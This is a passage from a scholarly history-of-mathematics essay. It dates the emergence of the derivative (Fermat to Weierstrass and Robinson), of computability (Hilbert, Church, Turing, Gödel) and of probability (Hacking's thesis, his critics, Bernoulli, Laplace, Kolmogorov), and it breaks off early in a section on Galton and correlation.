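The idea came from Pappus of Alexandria, who had observed that a problem that generally has two solutions has only one at the maximum. If the line is 10 units long, cutting it at 4 or 6 gives a product of 24, but only cutting it at 5 gives 25. E is the distance between the two cuts. With A = 4 and E = 2, the equation B = 2A + E holds exactly. As the product rises towards 25, the cuts move together, and at the maximum E is zero.

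This makes the method plausible but doesn't justify it. Fermat divided by E, which is only allowed if E isn't zero, and then removed it as if it were zero. Grabiner points out that Fermat didn't call E infinitely small, say that it vanished, or present his calculation as a case of anything more general, such as a slope or a rate of change. Historians disagree about whether he thought of E as a small quantity. He used the same steps to find tangents without explaining why one procedure should solve both problems.

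Fermat did know that the procedure was general. In *On a Method for the Evaluation of Maxima and Minima*, which reached Descartes in January 1638, he found the tangent to a parabola, claimed that the method never fails, and said that he had also used it to find centres of gravity. The paper is translated in a collection by Kjeldsen and Sørensen (2012), *Asking and Answering Questions in the History of Mathematics*. Fermat later used the method to derive the law of refraction, by assuming that light takes the quickest path. Joseph-Louis Lagrange considered him the inventor of the calculus, according to MacTutor's *A history of the calculus*. Bascelli, Bottazzi and colleagues prefer to call his work a "precalculus" in *Fermat, Leibniz, Euler, and the Gang*.

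The second description seems better. Fermat had a general method but no general quantity for it to calculate. Others came close to one over the next thirty years. In 1659 Johan Hudde gave a rule for polynomials that amounts to setting the derivative to zero. By the 1660s mathematicians understood that a curve has a flat tangent at its maximum, so one calculation could answer both of Fermat's questions. They still had no satisfactory definition of a tangent and did not yet see how tangents and areas were related in general.

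### Newton, Leibniz and Euler

Isaac Newton worked out his calculus in 1664–66, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked out his in 1675. Each brought the existing methods under two general concepts, which we now call the derivative and the integral, and invented a notation that made them easy to use. Each also showed that finding a derivative and finding an area are inverse operations.

Newton gave an argument for this in 1669. Suppose that the area under a curve, from zero up to x, is z = x³. If x grows by a small amount *o*, the area grows by

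(x + *o*)³ − x³ = 3x²*o* + 3x*o*² + *o*³

The extra area is a thin strip of width *o*. Dividing its area by *o* gives the height of a rectangle with the same width and area, v = 3x² + 3x*o* + *o*². Newton then let *o* vanish, so that the rectangle's height became the height of the curve, y = 3x². The area therefore grows at a rate equal to the height of the curve.

The algebra is the same as Fermat's, including the division by a quantity that later disappears. In an essay that Kjeldsen and Sørensen reprint, Kirsti Møller Pedersen writes that Newton and Leibniz were no more rigorous than their predecessors, and that their special merit was working out a general theory. That general theory is a good reason to date the discovery of the derivative to them.

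Their followers soon had to say what the disappearing quantity was. Leibniz's followers said it was an infinitesimal, a quantity smaller than any ordinary one but not zero. But infinitesimals break the Archimedean axiom, the rule that any quantity added to itself enough times will exceed any other. The Greek theory of ratios depended on this rule, and seventeenth-century mathematicians still based arithmetic and geometry on that theory. In 1687 Newton tried to avoid the difficulty by speaking of the limit that a ratio approaches as its two quantities vanish. He said that the ratio never passes this limit, and doesn't reach it until the quantities have diminished to infinity, which left people arguing about whether it ever reaches the limit. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that a quantity is either zero or not, and mocked Newton's vanishing increments as "the ghosts of departed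 quantities".

Most mathematicians kept using the derivative anyway. In 1739 Leonhard Euler solved the equation mx″ + kx = 0, which describes a weight of mass m bouncing on a spring of stiffness k. Here x″ is the derivative of the derivative of the position x, and the solutions are sines and cosines. Grabiner writes that by the middle of the century differential equations had become the most useful mathematical tool in the history of physics.

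Euler could also explain why Fermat's method works. Brook Taylor had published a way in 1715 to write the value of a function near x as a series, which in modern notation is

f(x + h) = f(x) + h f′(x) + (h²/2) f″(x) + …

Euler argued in 1755 that if h is small enough, the first term containing h in the series for f(x + h) outweighs all the later ones together. That term changes sign when h does, so unless f′(x) is zero, the function is higher on one side of x than at x itself, and x can't be a maximum. If f′(x) is zero, the h² term outweighs the later ones. Since h² is always positive, a negative f″(x) means a maximum and a positive one a minimum. Euler assumed that every function equals a series of this kind.

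Euler seems to have had the concept of the derivative. He could find the derivative of any formula he was likely to meet, recognise the same quantity in a spring and in a curve, and explain what followed when it was zero. Using a concept without defining it seems to be enough to count as having it when people can identify the same thing in different problems and reason about it directly. But Euler couldn't have told which functions have derivatives, because that requires a definition. He had little reason to ask, since nearly all the functions he worked with have them.

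### Three definitions

Lagrange gave the first of these definitions in 1797. He thought Newton's idea of a limit too unclear to serve as a foundation, and he wanted to reduce calculus to algebra. He believed he had proved that every function has a series

f(x + h) = f(x) + p(x)h + q(x)h² + …

except perhaps at a few isolated points, and he defined the derivative as p(x), the coefficient of h. In Fermat's example,

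(A + h)(B − A − h) = A(B − A) + (B − 2A)h − h²

so the derivative is B − 2A, which is zero when A = B/2. Lagrange did not have to divide by a vanishing quantity or drop anything.

Lagrange's definition also made the derivative a function. Newton had described it as a speed, and Leibniz as a ratio of infinitely small differences, with still smaller differences needed for a second derivative. Because Lagrange's derivative was a function like the one he started from, he could take its derivative in turn. The word "derivative" comes from his term *fonction dérivée*, and the notation f′(x) is also his.

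But Lagrange was wrong to assume that functions can generally be expanded in power series. His definition of the derivative relied on these series, so it worked only for functions with infinitely many derivatives. Cauchy pointed out that even such a function may not equal its series. If e^(−1/x²) is taken as zero at x = 0, every coefficient in its series there is zero, yet the function is zero only at that point.

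Cauchy replaced Lagrange's definition in 1823. He defined the derivative as the limit, when it exists, of

(f(x + h) − f(x)) / h

as h goes to zero. In Fermat's example this ratio is B − 2A − h for every h except zero. It differs from B − 2A by exactly the size of h, so we can make the difference as small as we like by making h small enough. The limit is B − 2A, and at no point does anyone set h equal to zero. This answers Berkeley.

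Jean d'Alembert had defined the derivative as a limit of this ratio before Cauchy did, and his definition was fairly common by the end of the eighteenth century. According to Grabiner (1978), in *The Origins of Cauchy's Theory of the Derivative*, the two men differed in how they understood and used the definition. D'Alembert's only real use of it was to illustrate how to find the tangent to a parabola. Cauchy had dropped the old rule that a variable may never pass its limit, and he could translate the word "limit" into inequalities whenever a proof required it. In one proof he chose two very small numbers, δ and ε, such that whenever h is smaller than δ, the ratio is within ε of the derivative. He then proved a body of theorems this way.

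The inequality came from Lagrange, who had proved it as a property of the derivative. Cauchy knew Lagrange's work well, and took the 1797 book to his first engineering job. So he turned Lagrange's theorem into a definition, using words already in circulation. A historian who looked only for the earliest correct wording would credit d'Alembert and miss that the wording became adequate only when somebody knew how to reason with it.

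Bascelli and colleagues disagree that Cauchy had the modern concept, stating that no European mathematician before 1870 used the modern theory of limits. Cauchy defined a limit in words, as a fixed value that a variable approaches, "finishing by differing from that fixed value by as little as desired", and he continued to write about infinitely small quantities. However, *Episodes from the history of infinitesimals* (2025) acknowledges that the ε in his proofs of 1821 and 1823 is an ordinary number. The remaining disagreement is about whether someone who uses inequalities in his proofs but not in his definitions has the modern theory.

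Cauchy also mistakenly assumed that one δ would work at every point of an interval. For the curve y = √x between 0 and 1, the ratio settles down more slowly the closer x is to zero, so no single δ works for the whole interval. In the 1840s several mathematicians, including Cauchy, worked out the distinction between a δ for each point and one δ for all points. Grabiner describes the mistake as a defect of Cauchy's definition, but it seems to lie in his proofs, because the definition concerns only one value of x at a time.

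Karl Weierstrass, who began lecturing in Berlin in the 1850s, put the inequalities into the definition. In modern form, f′(x) = L if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

|(f(x + h) − f(x))/h − L| < ε whenever 0 < |h| < δ

This definition does not refer to motion, approach or vanishing quantities. In 1872 Weierstrass presented a continuous function that has no derivative at any point. Cauchy's phrase "when it exists" had allowed for such a function, but nobody could have proved that one exists from an intuitive picture of smooth curves.

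Weierstrass's version changed how mathematicians reasoned about derivatives but not which functions have them. In the terms used earlier, it did not correct Cauchy's definition, so Cauchy's 1823 definition gives the better date. Someone who thinks a definition must say exactly what "limit" means will prefer the date of Weierstrass's version.

### Robinson's infinitesimals

For most mathematicians, Weierstrass's definition removed any need for infinitesimals. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson reintroduced them rigorously in what he called nonstandard analysis. He added new numbers to the ordinary ones, including infinitesimals that are greater than zero but smaller than ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Results from modern logic guarantee that the larger system follows the same rules of arithmetic as the ordinary numbers. Every finite number in it is infinitely close to exactly one ordinary number,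 called its standard part.

Robinson could then define the derivative as the standard part of (f(x + E) − f(x))/E, provided the result is the same for every nonzero infinitesimal E. In Fermat's example the ratio is B − 2A − E, and its standard part is B − 2A. We can divide by E because it isn't zero, and we can drop it afterwards because the standard part is the nearest ordinary number. This definition gives the same derivatives as Cauchy's for all ordinary functions.

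Historians disagree about whether Robinson vindicated Leibniz or his admirers are reading a modern theory into old texts. Both sides accept that Leibniz called infinitesimals fictions, but they disagree about what kind. In *On the Unviability of Interpreting Leibniz's Infinitesimals through Non-standard analysis*, Arthur and Rabouin oppose the modern reading on the basis of Leibniz's own conception of quantity, number and magnitude. In earlier work, quoted in *Leibniz's well-founded fictions and their interpretations* (2018), Arthur had argued that Leibniz's mature calculus was "fully in accord with the Archimedean Axiom". On this reading, when Leibniz wrote of an infinitely small quantity, he was abbreviating a longer statement about ordinary quantities that can be made as small as one likes. If so, he meant something close to what Cauchy later said.

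In *Leibniz's Contested Infinitesimals*, Katz and Kuhlemann (2025) reply that Arthur and Rabouin misread the texts. Arthur and Rabouin conclude from Leibniz's definition of quantity that he thought infinitesimals were contradictory. Katz and Kuhlemann deny that this follows, and argue that he used genuine infinitesimals while regarding them as fictions. *Infinitesimals, Imaginaries, Ideals, and Fictions* (2013), an earlier paper on the same side, argues that statements about these fictions can't simply be paraphrased to eliminate them. On this view, Leibniz could treat an infinitesimal as mathematicians treat the square root of −1, calculating with it without claiming that it measures anything in the world.

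The same paper concedes that Leibniz did not anticipate the logical techniques Robinson needed. Robinson's theory therefore shows that a calculus with infinitesimals can be consistent, which many people had doubted, but we can't learn from it what Leibniz had in mind. We can learn that only from his writings, which specialists still read differently. In *A philosophical history of infinitesimals* (2026), Kanovei, Katz and colleagues are still looking for the modern framework that suits him best. Canguilhem's rule about the burden of proof seems right here too, so it is up to Robinson's supporters to show that the two concepts are the same.

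The dispute affects the dates if we ask when someone first made Leibniz's own idea precise. If Arthur is right, Cauchy did it 139 years after Leibniz published, but if Katz is right, it took about 280 years. The dispute makes much less difference to the date for the derivative itself, because Robinson found a second way to define something mathematicians could already define, and his definition didn't change the value of any derivative.

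### The definitions of 1936

Since antiquity, people had followed computational procedures such as Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. They did not need to define "procedure", because anyone could check that a given one worked. A definition became necessary only when someone wanted to prove that no procedure exists for some task, since this is a claim about every possible procedure.

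David Hilbert posed two questions of this sort. In 1900 he asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann drew attention to the decision problem, which asks for a procedure to determine whether any given formula is valid in first-order logic, the basic logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". *The Two Origins of Modern Logic 1879, 1936* treats the 1928 problem as the guiding idea behind the work of 1936. Hilbert could pose it precisely enough to get a definite answer before anyone had a precise concept of a procedure, which is an exception to the general rule that the question can't be posed precisely before the concept exists.

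By 1936 logicians had several definitions of computability. Alonzo Church's was based on rules for rewriting expressions, and Kurt Gödel's on systems of equations, adapted from a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. Alan Turing's used a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* notes that Church's and Turing's definitions looked very different. All three nevertheless proved to pick out exactly the same functions. Church and Turing each used their own definition to show that no procedure solves the decision problem.

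The logician Robin Gandy, once Turing's student, called this a confluence of ideas in an essay of 1988. In his account people arrived at equivalent definitions because Hilbert's programme and Gödel's theorems had led them to the same question, but only Turing gave a direct argument for his answer. Turing considered a human clerk working with pencil and paper, and asked what the clerk could do in one step:

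- The clerk can distinguish only a limited number of symbols and see only a few of them at once.
- The clerk can be in only a limited number of states of mind.
- The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what happens next.
- In one step the clerk can do no more than change a symbol, move a short distance and enter a new state.

A machine with a tape can copy each of these steps, so it can calculate whatever the clerk can. Gandy thought this argument so strong that he called the conclusion a theorem.

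Gödel was not convinced when Church first suggested a definition to him in 1934, and he wasn't sure that his own equations covered every possible procedure. Agreement between definitions could not fully settle the question, since they might all be too narrow in the same way. Turing's analysis persuaded him because it gave a reason for each restriction. In 1946 Gödel added that computability, unlike provability, does not depend on the choice of a formal system. Stronger axioms let us prove more theorems but not compute more functions. He later told the logician Hao Wang that the sharp concept had been there all along, but that people had not seen it clearly before Turing.

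Stewart Shapiro disagrees with this last claim. In *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture* (2006) and elsewhere, he argues that the informal notion had open texture before the 1930s. For instance, nothing people had said or done determined whether a procedure counts if it needs more paper than the universe could hold. By allowing unlimited time and paper, Turing and the others sharpened the notion as well as describing it. Shapiro also thinks that computability is not special in this respect. *Computability Course Lecture 1*, from the University of Helsinki, quotes his remark that there are "theses everywhere" and lists a "Weierstrass thesis", the claim that the definition of continuity with δ and ε correctly captures the informal idea.

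Shapiro is probably right that the informal notion of computability could have been sharpened in more than one way, even though the definitions agree. Mathematicians sharpened "polyhedron" in different directions, but Church and Turing were both trying to show that some problems have no procedure at all, and for this purpose it makes sense to ignore limits on time and paper. Their shared purpose could have led them to the same precise concept even if the older notion had room for others. Stephen Cook's 1971 question about what computers can do quickly depends on a narrower concept, which would also have been a reasonable way to sharpen the old one. The end date stays the same either way, because specialists have had a precise concept since 1936.

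Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts that Church and Turing picked out the right functions but denies that Turing analysed the concept. Turing's machines work on symbols, so we need a notation that connects symbols with numbers. Suppose someone wrote a star after the numeral for n whenever the nth computer program eventually stops. A machine could then tell which programs stop by looking for stars, although Turing's results imply that no machine can do this from ordinary numerals. To rule out such a notation, we have to require that the notation be computable, which makes the analysis circular. This is a serious objection to Gödel's view of what Turing achieved, but it too does not change the date of the definition.

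### The dates for both cases

For the derivative, the problem date depends on whether Fermat was working on the same problem as the Greeks. They found tangents to particular curves, while he wanted a method for any curve with an equation, so 1630 seems more reasonable than the third century BC. He is also the earliest precursor with a clear influence on the calculus. Fandom's *History of calculus*, a wiki article, credits the Indian mathematician Bhāskara II with a concept of the derivative in the twelfth century, but counting him by the test of influence would require evidence that Fermat's generation had learned of his work. Medieval scholars at Merton College, Oxford, are possible European precursors. According to Clark University, they proved that a steadily accelerating body covers the same distance as one moving at its average speed. But Grabiner argues that the general concept of the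 derivative came from geometry rather than from the study of motion.

Newton described his calculus in a tract of October 1666 but did not publish it. Leibniz published first, in 1684, in a short and deliberately obscure article that Jacob and Johann Bernoulli had mastered by 1690. If formulation requires publication, its date is 1684. Acceptance is harder to date. Weierstrass never published his lectures, and his students gradually spread his methods across Europe. If Bascelli and colleagues are right, mathematicians accepted the modern definition after 1870, but they had accepted Cauchy's version earlier.

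The earliest candidate for a precursor to computability is Leibniz, who hoped to settle disputes by calculation and began working towards this in a tract of 1666. Someone who counts only direct influence could choose 1931, when Gödel used a narrower class of computable functions in his incompleteness proof. Church published his proposal in 1936, two years after suggesting it to Gödel. Logicians had probably accepted it by 1946, if Gödel's remarks that year represent what others thought.

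It is also uncertain when the concept of computability was revised. Shagrir argues in *Effective computation by human and machine* that if Turing and Church meant to describe human clerks, as Gandy thought, the concept has changed since 1936, because computer scientists now think of machines. In 1980 Gandy set out principles he thought any mechanical device must obey, and proved that a device obeying them can compute only what a Turing machine can. The change therefore seems not to have altered the class of computable functions.

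| Marker | Derivative | Computability |
|---|---|---|
| Problem date | About 1630, Fermat, or third century BC, Greek geometers (disputed) | 1928, Hilbert and Ackermann, or 1900, Hilbert (disputed) |
| Precursor date | About 1630, Fermat, or twelfth century, Bhāskara II (disputed) | 1666, Leibniz, or 1931, Gödel (disputed) |
| Formulation date | 1684, Leibniz, or 1666, Newton (disputed) | 1936, Church |
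| Definition date | 1823, Cauchy, or 1850s or later, Weierstrass (disputed) | 1936, Turing |
| Acceptance date | After 1870, or earlier for Cauchy's version (disputed) | By 1946 |
| Revision date | 1960s, Robinson (disputed) | After 1936 (disputed) |

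## Statistics: probability, correlation and causal effect

People used chance long before they had a theory of it, as they did with computational procedures. The ancients gambled, practised divination and drew lots to choose juries. Zabell (2011), in *Twenty Years After*, finds it surprising that a civilisation capable of Ptolemy's astronomy never developed a calculus of chances. Hacking thinks people before the seventeenth century lacked the concept of probability, while his critics think they had much of the concept but lacked the mathematics. Both sides agree the practice was ancient, so their dispute is a good test of whether a concept can be much newer than the practice.

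### Hacking's case for the decade around 1660

In his book, first published in 1975, Hacking wanted to explain why people still confused two meanings of probability. Daston points out that a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow could mean that it rained on 70 per cent of similar days in the past, which is a frequency, or that the forecaster is 70 per cent certain of rain, which is a degree of belief. Philosophers had tried giving the two meanings different names, but people went on mixing them up. Hacking suspected that they did so because the concept had included both from the start.

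The chapter *Opinion* (2013) starts from the old meaning of "probable", which was "approved by authority", and notes that older sentences using the word this way sound odd. In the eighteenth century, for example, the historian Edward Gibbon could still call a fact "probable but undoubtedly false". Renaissance scholars applied the word to opinions, as distinct from knowledge, which they could demonstrate.

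According to Hacking, these scholars had no concept of evidence provided by things. *The Emergence of Probability as Read by a Behavioural Decision Researcher* (Hirota, 2023) explains this with one of Hacking's examples. A neighbour telling you that there is a pig nearby is testimony, but the pig's tracks and smell are evidence provided by things, because they don't rely on anyone's word.

Hacking thought that this second kind of evidence came from medicine and alchemy. Astronomers could hope to demonstrate their results, but doctors had to work with signs. The sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus thought that God had written such signs into nature. Hirota reports that Paracelsus reasoned that the metal mercury should cure syphilis because people caught the disease in the marketplace, Mercury was the god of the market, and the planet Mercury shared its name with the metal.

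This reasoning was medically unsound, but it is important to Hacking's account. If God wrote the book of nature, a natural sign was testimony from the highest authority, so it made an opinion probable in the old sense. People could also check how often a sign was right. The Italian physician Girolamo Fracastoro, who died in 1553, distinguished signs of contagion that one could nearly always believe from those that one could often believe. A sign therefore offered both a reason for belief and a frequency. By 1650 Thomas Hobbes was writing that if a sign fails only about one time in twenty, a person may bet on the event at corresponding odds.

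Several people then developed these ideas within about ten years. Christiaan Huygens published a textbook on games of chance in 1657. In 1662 the *Port-Royal Logic*, by Pascal's associates Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, became the first book to measure something it called probability. It argued that fear of a harm should be proportional to its probability as well as its seriousness, and told readers terrified of thunder that lightning kills fewer than one person in two million. John Graunt drew statistical conclusions from London's death records the same year. In 1665 the young Leibniz, who knew nothing of the work in Paris, proposed measuring degrees of legal proof on a scale from 0 to 1. Hacking thinks so many people could take up the concept at once because an earlier change in the idea of evidence had made it available, and he doesn't credit any one of them with it.

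The weakest part of this account is the connection between signs and the mathematics. *On Hacking's Emergence of Probability*, by the historian Theodore Porter in Shells and Pebbles, calls Hacking's version of this connection somewhat strained, because mathematicians mostly avoided the word "probability" and preferred phrases like "doctrine of chances". Pascal could solve his problem of how to divide the stakes in an interrupted game without any idea of evidence. Suppose two players each stake 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and they have to stop when the score is two to one. If they played another round, the leader would either win all 64 or, at two all, be entitled to 32. He is therefore sure of 32 and has an even chance of the other 32, so he should take 48.

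Pascal was working out a fair division and didn't need to measure anyone's belief. Meusnier (2008), in *James Franklin, The science of conjecture*, prefers Ernest Coumet's 1970 explanation, which came five years before Hacking's book. Coumet argued that the numerical concept came from attempts to make just decisions under uncertainty, not from the older, qualitative concept of the probable. If Coumet was right, Hacking explained the origin of the word better than the origin of the mathematics.

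### Evidence before Pascal

In *On the Emergence of Probability* (1979), Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell argued against Hacking that the concept of evidence he dated to about 1660 was already present in ancient works on rhetoric and divination.

Roman teachers of rhetoric taught advocates how to argue from physical traces. Quintilian, writing in the first century AD, discussed bloodstained clothes as a sign of murder, but warned that the blood might have come from a sacrificed animal or a nosebleed. He was discussing evidence provided by things, and doing so in general terms rather than just using it in a case.

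Cicero connected the word "probable" with frequency. Early in the first century BC he defined the probable as what usually happens, what people generally believe, or something resembling these. In his book on divination he wrote that anyone who often plays knucklebones will sometimes make the best throw, called a Venus, and occasionally make it two or three times running. Cicero's definition includes both sides of Hacking's concept, but he listed them as alternatives and did not measure them on one scale.

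In the fourteenth century Nicole Oresme came closer to a calculation. He wanted to show that the planets probably never return exactly to an earlier arrangement, which would undermine astrology. He considered the hundred ratios from 2:1 to 101:1 and asked how often two of them are related by whole-number powers, as 4 and 8 are, since 4³ = 8². Only 25 of the 4,950 pairs are related in this way. Oresme concluded that two unknown ratios are probably unrelated, just as one should guess that a hidden number isn't a cube.

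This is the strongest medieval case, because Oresme counted possibilities and drew a conclusion about what is probable. But he did not turn 25 out of 4,950 into a degree of probability or give rules for combining such numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy* states that no pre-modern notion of probability was numerical. That seems correct if "numerical" means the probability itself has a numerical value, but too strong if it means nobody used numbers to support a claim about what was probable.

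These texts raise two difficulties for Hacking's method. He inferred that a concept was absent because he didn't find it in the texts he examined, and that inference is only as reliable as his selection of texts. He also explained the double meaning of probability by the circumstances in which people formed the concept. If Cicero already combined the two meanings, the circumstances of the 1650s can't explain how they first came together.

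The critics still had to explain why the subject grew so quickly after 1654. Garber and Zabell argued that the novelty was in the mathematics. In his 2011 slides, Zabell also suggested what may have delayed the mathematics in antiquity. Some Greek philosophers argued that when nothing favours one outcome over another, neither should happen, whereas we find it natural to count such outcomes as equally likely. Anaximander had used this argument to explain why the Earth stays where it is. Someone who applied it to a fair die would have had trouble explaining why the die lands on any particular face.

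Franklin's *The Science of Conjecture* (2001) greatly expanded the case against Hacking. Franklin complained that Hacking had ignored the law and almost everything written in Latin in the medieval and early modern periods. The complaint is serious because Latin was the international language of scholars, and judges spend much of their time weighing evidence that falls short of proof.

Medieval lawyers had a detailed system for grading evidence. Full proof normally required two good witnesses, so legal scholars who wrote commentaries on Roman law invented the "half-proof", which one witness could supply. They also graded weaker evidence, partly to decide when a judge could order torture. But a half-proof was not a probability of one half. Two half-proofs made a full proof, while two independent witnesses who each have an even chance of providing conclusive proof have only a three in four chance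 of providing it between them.

Merchants may have come closer. Insurers had to price the risk of shipwreck, and theologians debated which risky contracts were honest and which were disguised loans at interest. The Franciscan Peter John Olivi argued in the late thirteenth century that a merchant forced to lend his capital could charge for the profit he would probably have made. Meusnier considers Franklin's chapter on such contracts his most original synthesis and thinks it fits Coumet's explanation best.

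Franklin thinks that people became conscious of principles they had long followed in practice, much as everyone can see in perspective but painters took centuries to work out its rules. He accepts that the mathematical theory appeared suddenly, but attributes this to a general growth in mathematical culture. Seventeenth-century mathematicians wrote to one another much more and had better methods of calculation, which benefited every field they worked on. Meusnier objects that "sudden" means little in a history this long, and that Franklin exaggerates the break between qualitative and numerical probability even as he argues against another break.

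Hacking himself mentioned an even older example from the Indian epic *Mahābhārata*, in which a king estimates from a sample how many leaves and fruits a tree has. Hirota explains that Hacking set such cases aside by restricting his question to Europe. A precursor date for the whole world could therefore be as early as the epic.

### Hacking's reply

Hacking (1990) acknowledged "various discernible precursors" but still maintained that our idea of probability came into being only around 1660. In the preface to the 2002 French translation, which Meusnier quotes, he explained that he had avoided the word "birth" because a birth has no precursor, while an emergence is a sudden flowering from almost nothing.

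According to Hirota, Hacking gave a longer answer in the 2006 introduction. Hacking conceded that he had said too little about lawyers and doctors, but he accused Franklin of presenting ideas from different settings as though they shared a purpose and all led towards modern probability. He held that a web of ideas spread after about 1650, and that the older examples only resembled parts of it. He compared the change to an avalanche, in which slow, invisible changes suddenly have a large effect.

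Canguilhem made the same argument against precursors. It works well against the half-proof, whose arithmetic was different, but less well against Quintilian, who was asking whether a physical sign is good evidence, the question Hacking thought nobody could yet ask. Hacking originally claimed that one concept, the evidence of things, was missing. His reply defends the web instead, which only requires him to show that nobody had combined evidence, frequency, numbers and decisions.

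The second claim is much easier to accept. In 1709 Jacob Bernoulli's nephew Nicolaus wrote a doctoral thesis applying the new mathematics to the law. *Roman Law on the Just Price in Nicolaus Bernoulli's Mathematics* (Kennefick 2025) shows that this work had dramatic implications for a fundamental rule of contract law. The trouble it caused for the law would be harder to explain if mathematicians had only put numbers on principles that lawyers already understood.

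Daston thinks critics have largely accepted Hacking's way of putting the question, even though they reject his answer. Her own criticism is that neither Hacking nor Foucault, the French historian whose methods he used, explains how a surprising new idea becomes so familiar that people can't imagine being without it. Hacking thought little important happened to the concept of probability after it emerged, because philosophers have repeated the same few theories of it ever since. An early end date is therefore natural for him, but anyone who wants an acceptance date needs the history that Daston says is missing.

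Ancient gamblers didn't need the concept of probability to run their games. Norton (2022), in *Lotteries, Bookmaking and Ancient Randomizers*, argues that people can judge whether a device is fit for gambling without knowing the chance of each outcome. A lottery operator who sells a hundred tickets and pays half the takings to the winner knows his profit whoever wins. Norton adds that we shouldn't assume one theory was bound to cover dice, lots and every other such device.

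A concept can be new when the practice is old, as with numerical probability. Hacking's date of 1660 is right for the measurement of probability but much too late for the idea that one thing can be evidence of another, which Roman writers discussed explicitly long before then.

### Bernoulli, Laplace and Kolmogorov

Hacking dated the end of probability's emergence to 1713 because Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi*, published that year, analysed the concept and proved the first limit theorem about it. Bernoulli defined probability as a degree of certainty, which is to certainty as a part is to the whole. His theorem connected that degree with frequency.

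Bernoulli imagined an urn with 30 white pebbles and 20 black ones. If you repeatedly draw a pebble and replace it, the fraction of white pebbles drawn should settle near 3/5. He proved that with enough draws, you can make it as likely as you please that the fraction will lie within any chosen distance of 3/5. He also calculated, in the first result of its kind, that 25,550 draws are enough for odds of 1,000 to 1 that the fraction lies between 29/50 and 31/50. Modern methods reduce this number to about 6,500.

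Leibniz had doubted in his letters to Bernoulli that this could work for disease. He thought that an urn holds a definite number of pebbles, but nobody can list all the diseases. Hirota recounts that Bernoulli answered by imagining the human body as an urn containing diseases instead of pebbles. Bernoulli also wanted to infer an urn's unknown contents from an observed fraction, but his theorem works from known contents to the fraction. Thomas Bayes's essay, published in 1763, gave a method for the reverse problem.

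Bernoulli's concept also differed from ours. He allowed a claim to have 2/3 of certainty and its opposite 3/4, making both probable. Under the modern rules, the two numbers must add up to 1. This change did more than extend the concept to new cases, because Bernoulli was applying his degrees of certainty to evidence, the purpose he had introduced them for. Anyone who dates the end of the concept's formation to 1713 has to count later mathematicians' rejection of sums above 1 as a correction.

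In 1812 Pierre-Simon Laplace published the *Théorie analytique des probabilités*, which became the standard treatise. (Zabell's list of milestones gives 1820, the year of the third edition.) Laplace defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, provided all cases are equally possible. Hacking traces this definition back to Leibniz in 1678.

Two tosses of a coin can give HH, HT, TH or TT, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4. In 1754 Jean d'Alembert argued that it was 2/3, because you stop as soon as you get a head, which leaves only H, TH and TT. His mistake was to treat these three cases as equally possible. It is difficult to explain why they aren't without saying that H is more probable, which makes it circular to define probability by counting equally possible cases.

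Laplace's definition also runs into trouble when there are infinitely many cases. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. If you choose the ends of the chord at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. Choosing its midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing the midpoint anywhere in the circle gives 1/4. Laplace's definition doesn't determine which of these methods makes the chords equally possible.

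David Hilbert called for axioms of probability in 1900, and Kolmogorov published the ones that mathematicians now use in 1933. He began with a set of possible outcomes and a collection of events, each of which is a set of outcomes. In modern form, his axioms say that:

- every event A has a probability P(A), which is never negative
- the event that contains every outcome has probability 1
- if no two of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …, even if the list is infinite.

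Bertrand's puzzle then becomes three separate problems, because we have to specify P before we can calculate anything. The axioms don't determine which P fits a real circle on which someone is drawing chords.

*The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006), by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, examines what was new in this work. Most of Kolmogorov's ingredients already existed. Émile Borel had used measure theory, which generalises length and area, to calculate probabilities, and Maurice Fréchet had made the theory abstract enough to apply to any set of outcomes. Kolmogorov combined these ideas into a framework that covered the whole subject.

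Kolmogorov also gave a general definition of conditional probability that covers conditions with probability zero. The usual formula for the probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B), which becomes 0/0 if B has probability zero. But we might want to know the probability that someone weighs over 80 kilograms given that they are exactly 180 centimetres tall, even though an exact height has probability zero in a continuous model. He also showed how to build probabilities for processes with infinitely many steps.

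Most of the axioms fit both meanings of probability. Frequencies add up. If it rains on 30 days in a hundred and snows on 10 others, it rains or snows on 40. Degrees of belief should add up too, at least for someone who bets on them. Someone who pays 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60 pence for one worth £1 if it doesn't, is certain to lose 20 pence.

The rule for infinite lists is the exception. In the endless list of whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each number appears only once, so its long-run frequency is zero. But the frequency of "some whole number" is 1, and adding up zeros doesn't give 1. The same problem arises if you regard every whole number as equally likely to win a lottery. Bruno de Finetti, who took probability to be degree of belief, rejected the rule partly for this reason. Kolmogorov admitted that he had adopted it arbitrarily, as a restriction that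 had proved useful.

Shafer and Vovk explain that Kolmogorov interpreted probability in a way that his axioms don't require. He thought that when conditions repeat many times, the frequency of an event will almost certainly be close to its probability, and that an event with a very small probability will almost certainly not happen in a single trial. Most mathematicians used his axioms and ignored this interpretation. We can therefore date the end of the mathematical concept's formation to 1933, but Hacking's original puzzle remained, and in 2006 he predicted that it would still remain in 2035.

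### Correlation

The concept of correlation formed much faster. Breeders had long known that large parents tend to have large offspring, and early in the nineteenth century the anatomist Georges Cuvier wrote of the "correlation" of an animal's parts. Neither the breeders nor Cuvier had a numerical measure of how closely two things go together.

Francis Galton, an English scientist interested in heredity, reported experiments with sweet peas in 1877. The offspring of unusually large seeds were larger than average, but less so than their parents. In the mid-1880s he found the same pattern in the heights of 928 adults and their parents. When the parents' average height was 3 inches above normal, their children averaged about 2 inches above normal. But the parents of someone 3 inches above normal averaged only about 1 inch above it.

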